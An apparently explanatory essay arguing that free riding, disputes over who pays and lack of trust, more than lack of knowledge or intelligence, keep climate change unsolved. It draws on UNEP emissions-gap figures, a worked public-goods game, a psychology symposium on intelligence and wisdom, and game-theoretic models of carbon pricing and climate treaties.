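# Why better reasoning alone does not solve collective problems such as climate change

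## The question and the terms it needs

Climate change is the warming of the Earth caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. In the social sciences, it is the standard example of a problem that persists even though scientists have understood its cause for decades and engineers can already supply many of the remedies. One explanation is that people, including voters and leaders, know too little or reason too poorly. Another is that people struggle to act together because each gains by leaving the work to others, groups fight over who pays, and few trust the rest to do their part.

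### The climate in late 2026

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above the pre-industrial level and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an Emissions Gap Report that compares what countries have promised with what those goals require. The seventeenth came out on 21 October 2026. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a post on an environmental news blog, reproduces much of its executive summary.

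UNEP put the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion either way, so nobody can yet say that emissions have peaked. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions from land fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because it was a quieter year for wildfires, and this cancelled the increase. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes in all, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion.

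Long-term warming is now about 1.4°C, according to a separate UNEP study reported in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments carry out their national pledges under the Paris Agreement. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, explained that the figure falls to 2.1°C only if governments also reach their distant targets for net zero, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) makes its own, similar estimates: 2.7°C on current policies, 2.6°C on the targets for 2030 and 2035, and 1.9°C at the most optimistic. It judges that climate action overall has stalled for five years running.

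UNEP's projections are worse than a year earlier because, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement and researchers revised their estimates of past emissions. UNEP also dropped the goal of keeping warming to 1.5°C or at most a tenth of a degree above it, after concluding that this is no longer possible. It now measures countries against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the cuts required for this path and for staying below 2°C with the cuts countries have pledged, all relative to 2025.

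| Year | Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | Needed to stay below 2°C | Pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 11% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 24% | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% | 37% | – |

Even if countries kept every pledge, including those that poorer countries make on condition of outside help, emissions in 2035 would exceed the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes and the 2°C path by 6 billion. Against the older 1.5°C path, the excess would have been 25 billion. As Rogelj pointed out, the gap shrank because the newer path is less strict, not because countries made progress. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, as saying, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions." A month later, the annual UN climate conference, COP31, closed without an overarching deal (Xinhua, *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye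 without overarching deal*, 2026).

### What people know, and since when

The basic science is old. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put the figure near 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

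Governments have known about the risk of climate change since at least 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. In 1992 they signed a UN convention that aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Yet at the growth rates UNEP reports, world emissions were more than 50% higher in 2025 than in 1990. Economists also had a remedy, which was to put a price on carbon. A carbon price is a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, which a government sets with a tax or a market in permits. The English economist Arthur Pigou had argued in 1920 for taxing activities whose costs fall on other people, and Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990.

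In 2022 the IPCC's working group on emission cuts found that measures costing 100 dollars or less per tonne could lower the world's emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030, according to *IPCC Working Group 3*, a set of notes on its assessment. The working group counted 32 to 44 billion tonnes of possible cuts a year, more than half of them at under 20 dollars a tonne. A rough upper limit on the total cost is 2.6 trillion dollars a year, a little over 2 per cent of what the world economy produces. That assumes all 44 billion tonnes are cut, half at 20 dollars a tonne and half at 100. When the assessment came out, the IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, said in a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, "We have the tools and know-how required to limit warming."

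The estimate of a halving, however, describes what measures could achieve at a given price if people adopted them widely and soon. It does not cover whether any parliament would vote for them, and it is out of date, since 2030 is now about four years off and emissions have not fallen. UNEP's current path, which takes account of how fast countries can build wind farms, nuclear plants and the like, has emissions only 18 per cent lower in 2030.

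Some of the technology also cannot be bought yet. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy, has drawn up a route for the energy sector to reach net zero in 2050. In the 2023 update, which the IEA's *Advancing Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* summarises, about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide cuts needed in 2050 come from technologies not yet on the market, many of them for heavy industry and long-distance transport. In the original 2021 version, almost half the cuts relied on technology not yet past the demonstration stage. In the near term, though, the agency found that almost all the cuts can come from technologies and measures already available.

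UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires people to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and store it permanently. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* equates that to about eight years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. UNEP says it is uncertain whether people can remove and store that much.

The claim that "we already know what to do" is therefore true for roughly the next decade and for most of the cuts, but not for the last third of them or for reversing an overshoot. Missing inventions may explain why steel and aviation will still produce emissions in 2045, but they explain little of why countries have pledged cuts of 5 to 8 per cent for 2030 when the path requires 18.

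### Ten players and a pot

A small game shows how people can know exactly what to do and still fail to do it. Ten players each have 100 euros. Each decides once, in private, whether to keep the money or put it in a common pot. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who put in nothing.

If all ten give, the pot holds 1,000 euros, the organiser doubles it to 2,000, and each player ends with 200. If nobody gives, each keeps 100. If nine give and one keeps, the pot of 900 becomes 1,800 and pays 180 to each player. The nine end with 180, and the defector, who also kept the original 100, ends with 280.

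A player who gives 100 euros gets back a tenth of 200, which is 20, and so loses 80. The other nine gain 20 each, or 180 in total. Giving therefore benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off, however many others give. If each player chooses what earns them the most, all ten keep their money and end with half of what they could have had.

Economists call the doubled pot a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone, including those who did not help pay for it. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. In a collective action problem, everyone gains if all contribute, but each gains more by letting others contribute instead. Keeping the climate stable is a collective action problem because a country that closes its coal plants bears the cost at home, while the benefit spreads over the whole planet.

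Some failures to act together have a different cause. Suppose the organiser adds a rule that whenever six or more players give, each giver gets a bonus of 100 euros and nobody else does. The table shows what one player ends up with, depending on how many of the other nine give.

| Others who give | Player keeps (either game) | Player gives, no bonus | Player gives, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
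| 4 | 180 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 120 | 220 |
| 9 | 280 | 200 | 300 |

With the bonus, a player who expects fewer than five others to give still does better by keeping, but one who expects five or more does 20 euros better by giving. The game can now settle with everybody giving and ending with 300, or with nobody giving and everybody ending with 100, and no player can gain by switching alone in either case. This is a coordination problem, in which each player wants to act if enough others act but has difficulty knowing what they will do. Electric cars are somewhat similar. They suit a driver better once many other drivers have them, because then there are chargers along the road.

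Information has different effects in the two games. Without the bonus, a player who learned for certain that all the others would give would still be 80 euros better off keeping the money. With the bonus, the same player would be 20 euros better off giving. But a player who gives loses 80 euros if too few others do, so giving is the better bet only if the player is more than 80 per cent sure that enough others will give. Ten people can all want the 300 euros and know the rules perfectly, yet end up with 100 each because each is only 70 per cent sure of the rest.

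Many real people care about more than their own earnings, which complicates this. A conditional cooperator contributes if others do. Without the bonus, such a person will give up the 80 euros rather than exploit nine people who gave, but will not be the only one to pay. A group of conditional cooperators therefore faces a coordination problem even where the money alone would create a collective action problem.

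### Knowledge, intelligence and rationality

Arguments about "better reasoning" often go wrong because they switch between meanings of the term. This report uses it for any gain in knowledge, intelligence or rationality, and specifies which one where the difference matters.

Knowledge is true belief that rests on good grounds. A society can have knowledge that most of its members lack. Climate scientists may know something that the median voter has never heard of, and a minister may know it and act against it. Intelligence is general mental ability, which IQ tests are meant to measure. It helps people acquire knowledge but doesn't guarantee it, and even the most intelligent person alive in 1750 did not know that burning coal would warm the planet.

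Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence. A player who has watched five rounds in which nobody gave, and who still expects everybody to give in the sixth, lacks it. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's own goals, which need not be selfish. In the game without the bonus, giving costs a player 80 euros and brings the others 180, so a player who values a euro in someone else's pocket at more than about 44 cents does best by giving, even if everyone else keeps. A player who cares only about money does best by keeping. Both can be rational, and a course in logic would not move either toward the other's choice. It might even harm the group, if some players had been giving only because they had not worked out that keeping would earn them more.

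### Trust, and who pays

The ten players can solve this by appointing a collector who takes 100 euros from everyone, so nobody can keep their money. Each then ends with 200 euros. Governments do this with taxes, and it works as long as the players trust the collector. Suppose they suspect that half the money will go missing. Then only 500 euros would reach the pot, the organiser would double them to 1,000, and each player would end with 100, the same as if nobody had contributed. Players who expect even more to go missing have good reason to vote against the collector, although they understand the game completely and want the public good.

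Political trust is the belief that a government will do what it promises, competently and fairly. Social trust is the belief that most other people will do their part. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. The collector depends on political trust. The bonus game has no collector and depends on social trust instead, and the threshold of 80 per cent measures how much of it the players need.

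If the collector takes the 100 euros from only four players, the pot of 400 becomes 800 and pays 80 to each of the ten. The four who paid end with 80, a loss of 20, and the other six end with 180. The group's total rises from 1,000 euros to 1,400, and six of the ten will vote for the plan, but the four have good reason to fight it. This is a distributive conflict, a struggle inside a country over who gains and who loses from a policy. Coal miners and the owners of coal plants are in roughly the position of the four. The six winners could cover the four players' losses for about 13 euros each, which would leave nobody worse off. But the four will accept that deal only if they believe that the payments will come and continue, which again requires political trust.

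Somebody in office must also want to push such a deal through. Political will is the readiness of those in power to adopt a policy, accept the political damage it does them and keep it in force. People often use the phrase for whatever was missing when a policy failed, which explains nothing. The three parts of the definition at least make it possible to ask which one failed. For example, a government may pass a carbon tax and lose the next election over it, and its successor may repeal the tax.

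### The claim

The claim examined here is that large collective problems such as climate change persist more because of free riding, conflict over who pays and lack of trust than because people lack knowledge or intelligence. If so, better reasoning alone would not solve these problems while those obstacles remain.

Two objections are serious. The first is that knowledge and intelligence produce inventions, which can make contributing cheap enough to benefit the contributor. In the game without the bonus, a player who contributes 100 euros gets back only 20. If an invention let a player put the same amount in the pot at a cost of 15, that player would gain 5 whatever the others did, and the collective action problem would be gone. Something similar has happened with solar power. IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* estimates that about 80 per cent of the world's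 solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas, partly because solar power has become cheaper.

The second objection is that knowing how to write a treaty that countries will keep, or how to design a tax that survives an election, is also knowledge. If people lack it, then some of what looks like a failure of trust or will is ignorance of politics rather than physics. The word "alone" makes the claim compatible with both objections. How strong they are depends on evidence about what people do when they know more or think better.

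## The argument that smarter people would not solve these problems

By one measure, people became better at thinking during the twentieth century. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. Few people notice the rise because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100.

In 2018 the *Journal of Intelligence* ran a symposium on why higher intelligence has not solved more of the world's problems. Its organiser, the Cornell psychologist Robert Sternberg, opened it with *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*. If intelligence helps people adapt to the world, he asked, and IQs have risen by 30 points or more, "why are there so many unresolved and dramatic problems in the world"? Thirty points is the gap between an average score and a gifted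 one, yet the problems Sternberg listed as unsolved included climate change, pollution, terrorism and deaths from opioids. He warned that the answers would be speculative, since nobody had good data on how to apply intelligence or wisdom to such problems.

The 30-point figure needs a slight qualification. According to *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, scores worldwide rose by about that much between 1909 and 2013, but the trend has recently slowed in the United States and reversed in Denmark. The gains were also uneven across subtests. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 twins tested in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Children born ten years later scored about three points higher, but on eight of the eleven subtests the rise did not quite match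 how strongly the subtest reflects general ability, which psychologists call *g*.

Some researchers call such gains "hollow", meaning that people improved at particular puzzles without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, pointing out that people take the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury seriously even though it affects some abilities more than others. Either way, mental abilities did not all rise by the same amount over the century, which makes it a messier test than Sternberg's question implies.

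### Intelligence in the service of one side

Sternberg argued that the kind of intelligence IQ tests measure serves whoever has it. A person or group can use it to get ahead at everyone else's expense, which shrinks the common good. Clever people developed nuclear weapons and poison gas, as well as the fossil fuels that now warm the planet. He compared societies that select their young by test scores to the servant in an old Mesopotamian tale, who sees Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death has an appointment with him the next day.

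This fits the game with ten players and a pot, in which a player who wants only money makes no mistake by keeping it. Sternberg added that groups that gain in the short run will also lose in the long run, because everyone will eventually suffer if climate change continues. The ten players are in the same position, but knowing this doesn't reduce the money each of them gives up by contributing.

On this view, people lack wisdom. Sternberg defined it as using one's abilities and knowledge for a common good, by balancing one's own interests against other people's over both the short and long term. In a second essay for the symposium, *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It* (2018), he suggested that wisdom is scarce because people have limited working memory, attention and mental speed, so schools that reward recall and analysis leave less room for creative, practical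 and wise thinking. He offered no measurements of wisdom over the century in which IQs rose, and his explanation remains a conjecture.

The claim that wiser people would solve these problems also depends largely on how wisdom is defined. A wise player gives to the pot mainly because that player cares about the other nine, and caring about them is a goal rather than a skill. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who studies rationality, raised a related problem in his contribution to the symposium, *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018). He asked how anyone would know the right balance, such as whether a wise person gives half their concern to themselves and half to their family, or 80 per cent to themselves, 10 to their nation and 10 to the world. He suspected that people would find wisdom mostly on their own side of politics.

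Funke (2021), in *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems*, later pointed instead to a lack of skill in handling complex systems, whose many linked parts keep changing and are partly hidden. A planner who wants to cut emissions needs that skill, but it gives a government no reason to cut them if the government would rather leave the job to others.

### What has improved, and a pill for the rest

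Stanovich made three replies to Sternberg's question. The first was that many of the world's problems have shrunk. Drawing on Steven Pinker's history of violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he noted that violence, hunger and poverty all fell over the same period that IQs rose. The problems that remain may be the hardest ones.

Lists of unsolved problems make intelligence look useless because they leave out the problems people have already solved. Sternberg's list, for example, omits smallpox because doctors eradicated it. Still, IQ scores could have risen alongside such progress without causing it. Stanovich thought that growing rationality, which schooling and scientific habits of mind encourage, might deserve as much credit for it as IQ. The progress also hasn't extended to climate change.

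His second reply was that some problems need rationality more than intelligence. An IQ test has clear questions and measures how well a person can think when told to. Tests of rational thinking, such as the one Stanovich's group has built, often include an obvious wrong answer that the person has to notice and resist. Intelligent people frequently fail to do this. Doctors judge the same treatment differently depending on how the odds are worded, and professional traders lose money through overconfidence.

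To show the difference, Stanovich borrowed a thought experiment from a 1985 book by Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up with one more slot in working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Both men doubted that much would change. They expected people to keep using treatments that do not work, making the same bad investments and misjudging the same risks, only faster.

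This forecast is hard to dispute for the next morning, but it is less convincing over thirty years. Some of the people who took the pill are chemists and engineers, and small improvements in their thinking might together produce a much better battery. Scores on tests of intelligence and rational thinking are also somewhat correlated, so a gain in one might bring a small gain in the other. But the pill seems to do little for collective action problems, for a reason that Stanovich did not give. It does not change the payoffs, so ten players with an extra memory slot each would still lose 80 euros by giving.

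A pill that made people more rational would help more than one that made them more intelligent, but perhaps not with collective problems. Stanovich expected a rationality pill to get more people to wear seat belts, save for retirement and stop texting while driving. In most of those cases, one person can gain without anyone else losing. He suspected that the big problems persist because they are closer to zero-sum, with one side gaining at another's expense.

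### Whether climate policy is a clash of values

That suspicion led to Stanovich's third reply. He argued that some items on Sternberg's list call for compromises between people who want different things, so "remedy" is the wrong word. Measures against pollution and warming often restrain growth, and their cost tends to fall hardest on the poor. Stanovich had lived in cities that made driving expensive, and he saw poorer people switch to buses while he kept driving. He wrote that there is "no way to minimize global warming and maximize economic output" at the same time, and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

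Stanovich argued that nearly everyone would like poverty to be zero, but nobody knows the ideal value of the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality. Sweden, which people often praise for its equality, had seen the largest rise in the index of any rich country since 1985, and Swedes could not learn from any statistic whether that was too much. According to Stanovich, anyone who thinks that smarter citizens would all choose the level of inequality he prefers is showing myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes. Stanovich could also cite studies in which people who were better with numbers agreed no more about the climate than others did.

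His sentence about warming and output is correct about extremes, since a world that cared only about temperature would close its steelworks immediately. In practice, whether the next cut in emissions reduces output depends on the cut. Replacing a coal plant with solar power costs nothing extra where solar is cheaper, while making steel without coal is still expensive.

Halving emissions with the IPCC's measures would cause a permanent loss of at most about 2 per cent of income. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year would then reach any given level of income about eight months late. Warming also does damage. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, warned that the strain people put on the environment now threatens further rises in the world's standard of living. Over a long enough period, protecting the climate is therefore partly a way of protecting output.

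Stanovich rightly answers that "over a long enough period" contains a hidden value judgement, because the people who pay now are mostly not the people who benefit later. If warming will do 1,000 euros of damage in 75 years, preventing it is worth 474 euros today to someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, but only 53 euros to someone who discounts it by 4 per cent. Better evidence can improve the forecast of how much richer people will be by then, which is part of the choice between those rates, but it cannot settle how much people who are not yet born should count.

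*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) distinguishes testable beliefs, which observation or expertise can check, from distal beliefs, which grow out of a person's worldview. The claim that burning coal warms the planet is testable, while the claim that a country should accept slower growth to limit the warming is distal. If the dispute over climate change were purely about values, people would agree that burning coal warms the planet and argue only about whether to accept slower growth.

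*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (2026) covers 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries. People on the right were less convinced that humans cause climate change, and right-leaning politicians were even less convinced than their own voters. Among both politicians and citizens, this difference in belief accounted statistically for at least some of the link between ideology and support for climate policy. Politicians have access to briefings, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their doubts.

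Stanovich could reply that the doubts come from the values. Someone who dislikes carbon taxes has a motive to doubt the science, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. He could add that opponents often understand each other well. *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025) asked people to argue for the other side in three polarised debates and found high mutual understanding in all of them.

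Someone who cared more about growth than about the climate could accept the science and openly put growth first. A person who denies the science presumably feels that, if it were true, it would be a reason to act, which suggests that the two sides have more in common than their quarrel implies. The gap between left and right is also modest in much of the world. In a study of 60 countries, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (2024), liberals' average support for nine climate policies was 70.5 out of 100 and conservatives' was 67.1. But it is easy to support a policy in a survey, and the answers are weak evidence of who would pay for it.

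The weakest point in Stanovich's argument is that he infers people's values from their behaviour. He treats the current level of climate protection as a compromise between people who want more and people who want less. But the ten players in the game all want the same thing and still leave the pot empty, so it would be wrong to infer that the pot is worth nothing to them. Governments set themselves the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and their pledges miss it. Perhaps they never meant it, as Stanovich might say, but they would behave in much the same way if they did mean it and each was waiting for the others to act.

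### Governments, and the citizens who choose them

In his own essay for the symposium, Baron described most of the big problems as failures of government. In some poor countries the state barely works, and in others corruption has become normal. In rich democracies, voters accept unfounded theories about their troubles and then back policies that hurt them. The world as a whole has hardly any government, only international institutions that are weak and getting weaker.

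Baron deliberately left personal behaviour off the list. He argued that shrinking our own carbon footprints, which people often propose as the answer to global warming, is difficult without infrastructure and laws that only governments can supply. He also argued that people will sacrifice only so much for others, however often activists urge them to. He gave the example of fishers, who he said will not cut their catch to a sustainable level unless they face punishment for over-fishing.

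If governments are the problem, the abilities that matter are those that make good citizens. Baron thought that raw ability helps, but that a habit he calls actively open-minded thinking (AOT) matters more. He describes thinking as searching for possible answers, evidence and goals, then drawing conclusions from the results. Someone who practises AOT searches for as long as it is worth the effort, looks as hard for reasons against a favourite answer as for reasons in its favour, and is only as confident as the search justifies.

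Actively open-minded thinking also gives citizens a way to judge other people. Nobody has time to master trade, immigration and crime, so voters have to rely on authorities. They can still ask whether an expert or a candidate has taken criticism seriously or merely sounds confident. Baron believed that authoritarian politicians win support from people who mistake confidence for expertise.

Schools can apparently teach students to look for arguments on both sides of an issue. Baron describes a sixteen-session course in which Perkins and colleagues taught this to high-school students, nearly doubling the number of arguments the students gave against their own position. A far larger project in Venezuela raised children's IQ scores by teaching them to think, but it depended on political support, which it lost when the government changed and the country's Ministry of Intelligence closed.

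The evidence that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) goes with good judgement is fairly strong. Researchers measure AOT with a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether changing one's mind is a sign of weakness. Stanovich and Toplak report that scores on one version correlated with all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, and predicted performance on 17 of them over and above general mental ability. *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, their later survey of US adults, found that people with high AOT scores were lower on both left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. They were also better at telling real conspiracies from false ones, and less inclined to accept government claims uncritically or to see hidden plots everywhere. This is roughly what Baron would want in a voter. But Dolan (2026) noted in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal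 ideology* that all 682 participants came from a single online platform and described themselves. Such correlations also do not show that teaching AOT would make anyone a better citizen.

Scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT), however, do not predict whether people avoid myside bias, which AOT is supposed to prevent. Stanovich and Toplak describe one study in which liberals and conservatives with high scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores, and another that did not find the gap widening or narrowing. They argue that this is because people can step back from an ordinary belief but not from a conviction, which carries emotion and a sense of who they are. They concede that AOT will be least useful in some of the areas where people need it most, including politics.

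Baron wrote that ordinary democracy is the way to solve every failure on his list except the last, the weakness of world government. That exception matters for climate change, because even an excellent government elected by open-minded voters would have to deal with nearly 200 others. Better citizens might help by choosing leaders willing to make international agreements, and Baron counted isolationism among the policies that bad reasoning produces. But a voter who has weighed all the evidence fairly can still conclude that other countries will not do their part.

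### The bottleneck claim

Sternberg, Stanovich and Baron disagree about what is missing, but none of them thinks that more raw intelligence would supply it. The claim that cooperation is the bottleneck goes further, because it implies that more knowledge alone would not bring more progress either, as long as cooperation is the scarcer of the two.

If knowledge (K) and cooperation (C) are complements, each is of little use without the other, like a recipe and its ingredients. A simple formula for the outcome (Y) is then Y = 2/(1/K + 1/C). If they are substitutes, more of one makes up for less of the other, as in Y = (K + C)/2. The table shows how Y changes in each case when K or C doubles.

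| | At the start | Knowledge doubles | Cooperation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1.60 | 1.78 (+11%) | 2.67 (+67%) |
| Substitutes | 2.50 | 4.50 (+80%) | 3.00 (+20%) |

With complements, even unlimited knowledge could raise Y only from 1.6 to 2, a gain of 25 per cent. But this depends on the starting point. If knowledge were the scarce one, with K = 1 and C = 4, doubling it would raise Y by 67 per cent. The bottleneck claim therefore requires both that knowledge and cooperation are complements and that cooperation is the one in short supply.

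These figures are illustrative, because nobody can count cooperation in units and other formulas would give other percentages. The formulas also assume that K and C change independently, which Baron would dispute, since he expects better thinking to produce better government. If doubling K also raised C by a tenth, the gain in the complements case would be 21 per cent instead of 11. Stanovich would object to Y itself, because people who want different amounts of climate protection disagree on what counts as progress.

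People disagree about whether better reasoning can produce substitutes for cooperation, and the answer may differ from one part of the problem to another. Cheap solar power looks like such a substitute, because a country that installs it saves money whatever its neighbours do. But a more accurate count of fish would probably do little to save them if nobody enforces the fishing agreement.

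## Free riding between countries

No authority can fine a government for burning too much coal the way a government can fine a fisher for taking too many fish. Economists have a standard model of how selfish governments act without such enforcement. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) derived a general form of this model in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* and checked it against the carbon prices that countries actually charge.

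### What a selfish country would do

Suppose that countries differ only in population and that each government cares only about its own people. Each tonne of emissions cut, wherever it happens, brings a tiny benefit to every person on Earth. A country cuts its cheapest tonnes first, so each further tonne costs more than the last. Its government keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost more than its citizens together would gain.

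Write n for the country's population and b for the benefit that one more tonne of cuts brings to each person. The selfish government stops where the cost of the last tonne, the marginal cost, equals n × b. Somebody deciding for the whole world would stop where it equals N × b, with N the world's population. To get there with a carbon price, a government sets the price equal to that marginal cost, because firms will make every cut that is cheaper than paying the charge. Dividing the selfish price by the best price for the world then gives a simple rule:

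selfish price = best price for the world × the country's share of the world's population

If the best carbon price is 200 dollars a tonne and each tonne does the same damage however much countries cut, one tonne of cuts is worth about two millionths of a cent to each of the world's 8.2 billion people. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people, acting only in its own interest, sets a price of 8 dollars. Sweden, with about 0.13 per cent, sets one of about 26 cents. Sweden gets back less than a seven-hundredth of what the world gains from its cuts, compared with the tenth of the group's gain that a player in the game with the pot got back from a contribution.

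If each extra tonne does more damage than the last, selfish countries leave the world hotter, which raises b and makes all their prices somewhat higher. The ratio between any two countries' prices stays the same, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that it also does not depend on the cost of cuts. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, uses a version in which a country's share of world output replaces its share of population. That raises the price to 50 dollars for the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, and to about one dollar for Sweden.

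In this model, better reasoning about how to reach one's own goals makes the collective outcome worse. A Swedish minister might keep a high carbon price in the vague belief that it protects Sweden from warming. If a careful adviser points out that cutting the last tonne of emissions costs Swedes 67 dollars and brings them 26 cents in benefits, a minister who cares only about Swedes will lower the price.

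Better knowledge of the climate helps a little. If scientists found that warming does twice as much damage as they had thought, a country with 4 per cent of the world's people would raise its carbon price from 8 to 16 dollars, but the best price for the world would rise from 200 to 400.

A government that counts every person on Earth equally sets its carbon price at 200 dollars, whether it governs ten million people or a billion. If damage accelerates as the world warms and all other governments are selfish, it sets the price above 200 dollars to prevent some of the worst harm by itself.

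Some experts seem to think this way. In a companion survey, three of the same economists asked researchers who had published on carbon pricing what price they would recommend. On the whole, they recommended a higher price for their own country acting alone than for the world, provided their country could also charge imports for their carbon. They presumably understood free riding better than most people and did not recommend it, though they gave up nothing by making a recommendation.

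Foresight can make free riding worse. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models governments that both emit and invest in clean technology over many years. A government that looks ahead sees that if it emits more now, other countries will face a worse climate later and respond by cutting more. It also sees that a country with many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply and so gets a tougher target at the next negotiation. Both are reasons to emit more and invest less, and a government that considered only the current year would miss them.

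### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Governments could sign a treaty to prevent free riding, but each is free to stay out or to leave later. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett studied which climate treaties would last under these conditions. He looked for self-enforcing treaties, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Harstad gives a version with ten identical countries that is simple enough to work out by hand. Each unit of emissions a country cuts beyond what it would cut out of self-interest brings a benefit of 1 to every other country. Cutting x extra units costs the country itself x²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members together. With ten members, an extra unit cut by one brings a total benefit of 9 to the others, so each cuts nine extra units. With three members, each cuts two. If a country leaves, it drops its extra cuts,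 and every remaining member cuts one unit less.

| Members | Extra cuts by each | Gain to a member that stays | Gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

A treaty among all ten countries is best for the group, but each member would do better by leaving while the others stay. A country that leaves saves 40.5 and loses only 9, because each of the nine remaining members cuts one unit less. Members leave until only three remain, and those three are indifferent between staying and leaving. Together they make 6 units of extra cuts, compared with 90 under a treaty of all ten, and the ten countries' combined gain is 48 instead of 405.

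More knowledge does not enlarge this treaty. If warming turns out to do twice the damage, the gain from staying and the gain from leaving both quadruple. If an invention halves the cost of every cut, both gains double. Because the two gains grow by the same factor in each case, the limit is still three members. The knowledge is still worth having, since members cut more in both cases.

Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members only if it improves little on what they would do without it. Schmidt and colleagues showed that when countries differ in size, a country joins only if its population is at least half that of all the other members combined, so a treaty can have at most two members. With current populations, those would be India and China, with a joint carbon price of about 70 dollars instead of 35 each. The United States, with about 350 million people, would need more than 1.4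 billion to want to join them.

Real treaties are much larger than this, which economists call a paradox. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 countries, averaging a cut in emissions of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. One of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement includes nearly every country, but each writes its own pledge. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) argues that countries join because of this freedom. They give less weight to other countries' interests than they would in a joint bargain, so membership is less of a burden.

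The ten-country example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each member values a benefit to another member at two ninths of the same benefit to itself. If all ten join, each cuts two extra units and gains 16. A country would also gain 16 by leaving, so all ten can stay. Their extra cuts total 20 units, which is over three times what the strict treaty of three achieves but less than a quarter of the 90 that would be best. The Paris pledges look much like this, since they cover nearly every country but fall far short of UNEP's path.

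The prediction that few countries will join also depends on the assumption that they decide only once. But countries meet every year, and one that cheats can expect the others to respond. Harstad shows that countries can sustain even the best possible treaty if they all threaten to go back to acting only in their own interest and all care enough about the future. Foresight therefore helps cooperation here, although it did harm in the earlier case. The threat is hard to believe, however, because countries that abandon their own cuts to punish a cheat also damage their own climate.

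Harstad also suggests that members sign a treaty for many years if everyone joins and for only a few if any country stays out. A short treaty discourages investment in clean energy, because countries expect to bargain again soon, and the resulting emissions also harm the country outside. That makes staying out less attractive, so a large treaty can survive. Political knowledge like this could make cooperation easier, although no government has tried Harstad's idea on the climate.

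### Tariffs on outsiders

In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a more credible punishment. A group of countries forms a climate club and agrees on a minimum carbon price. Members trade freely with each other and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from making them. The tariff is a penalty for staying out of the club.

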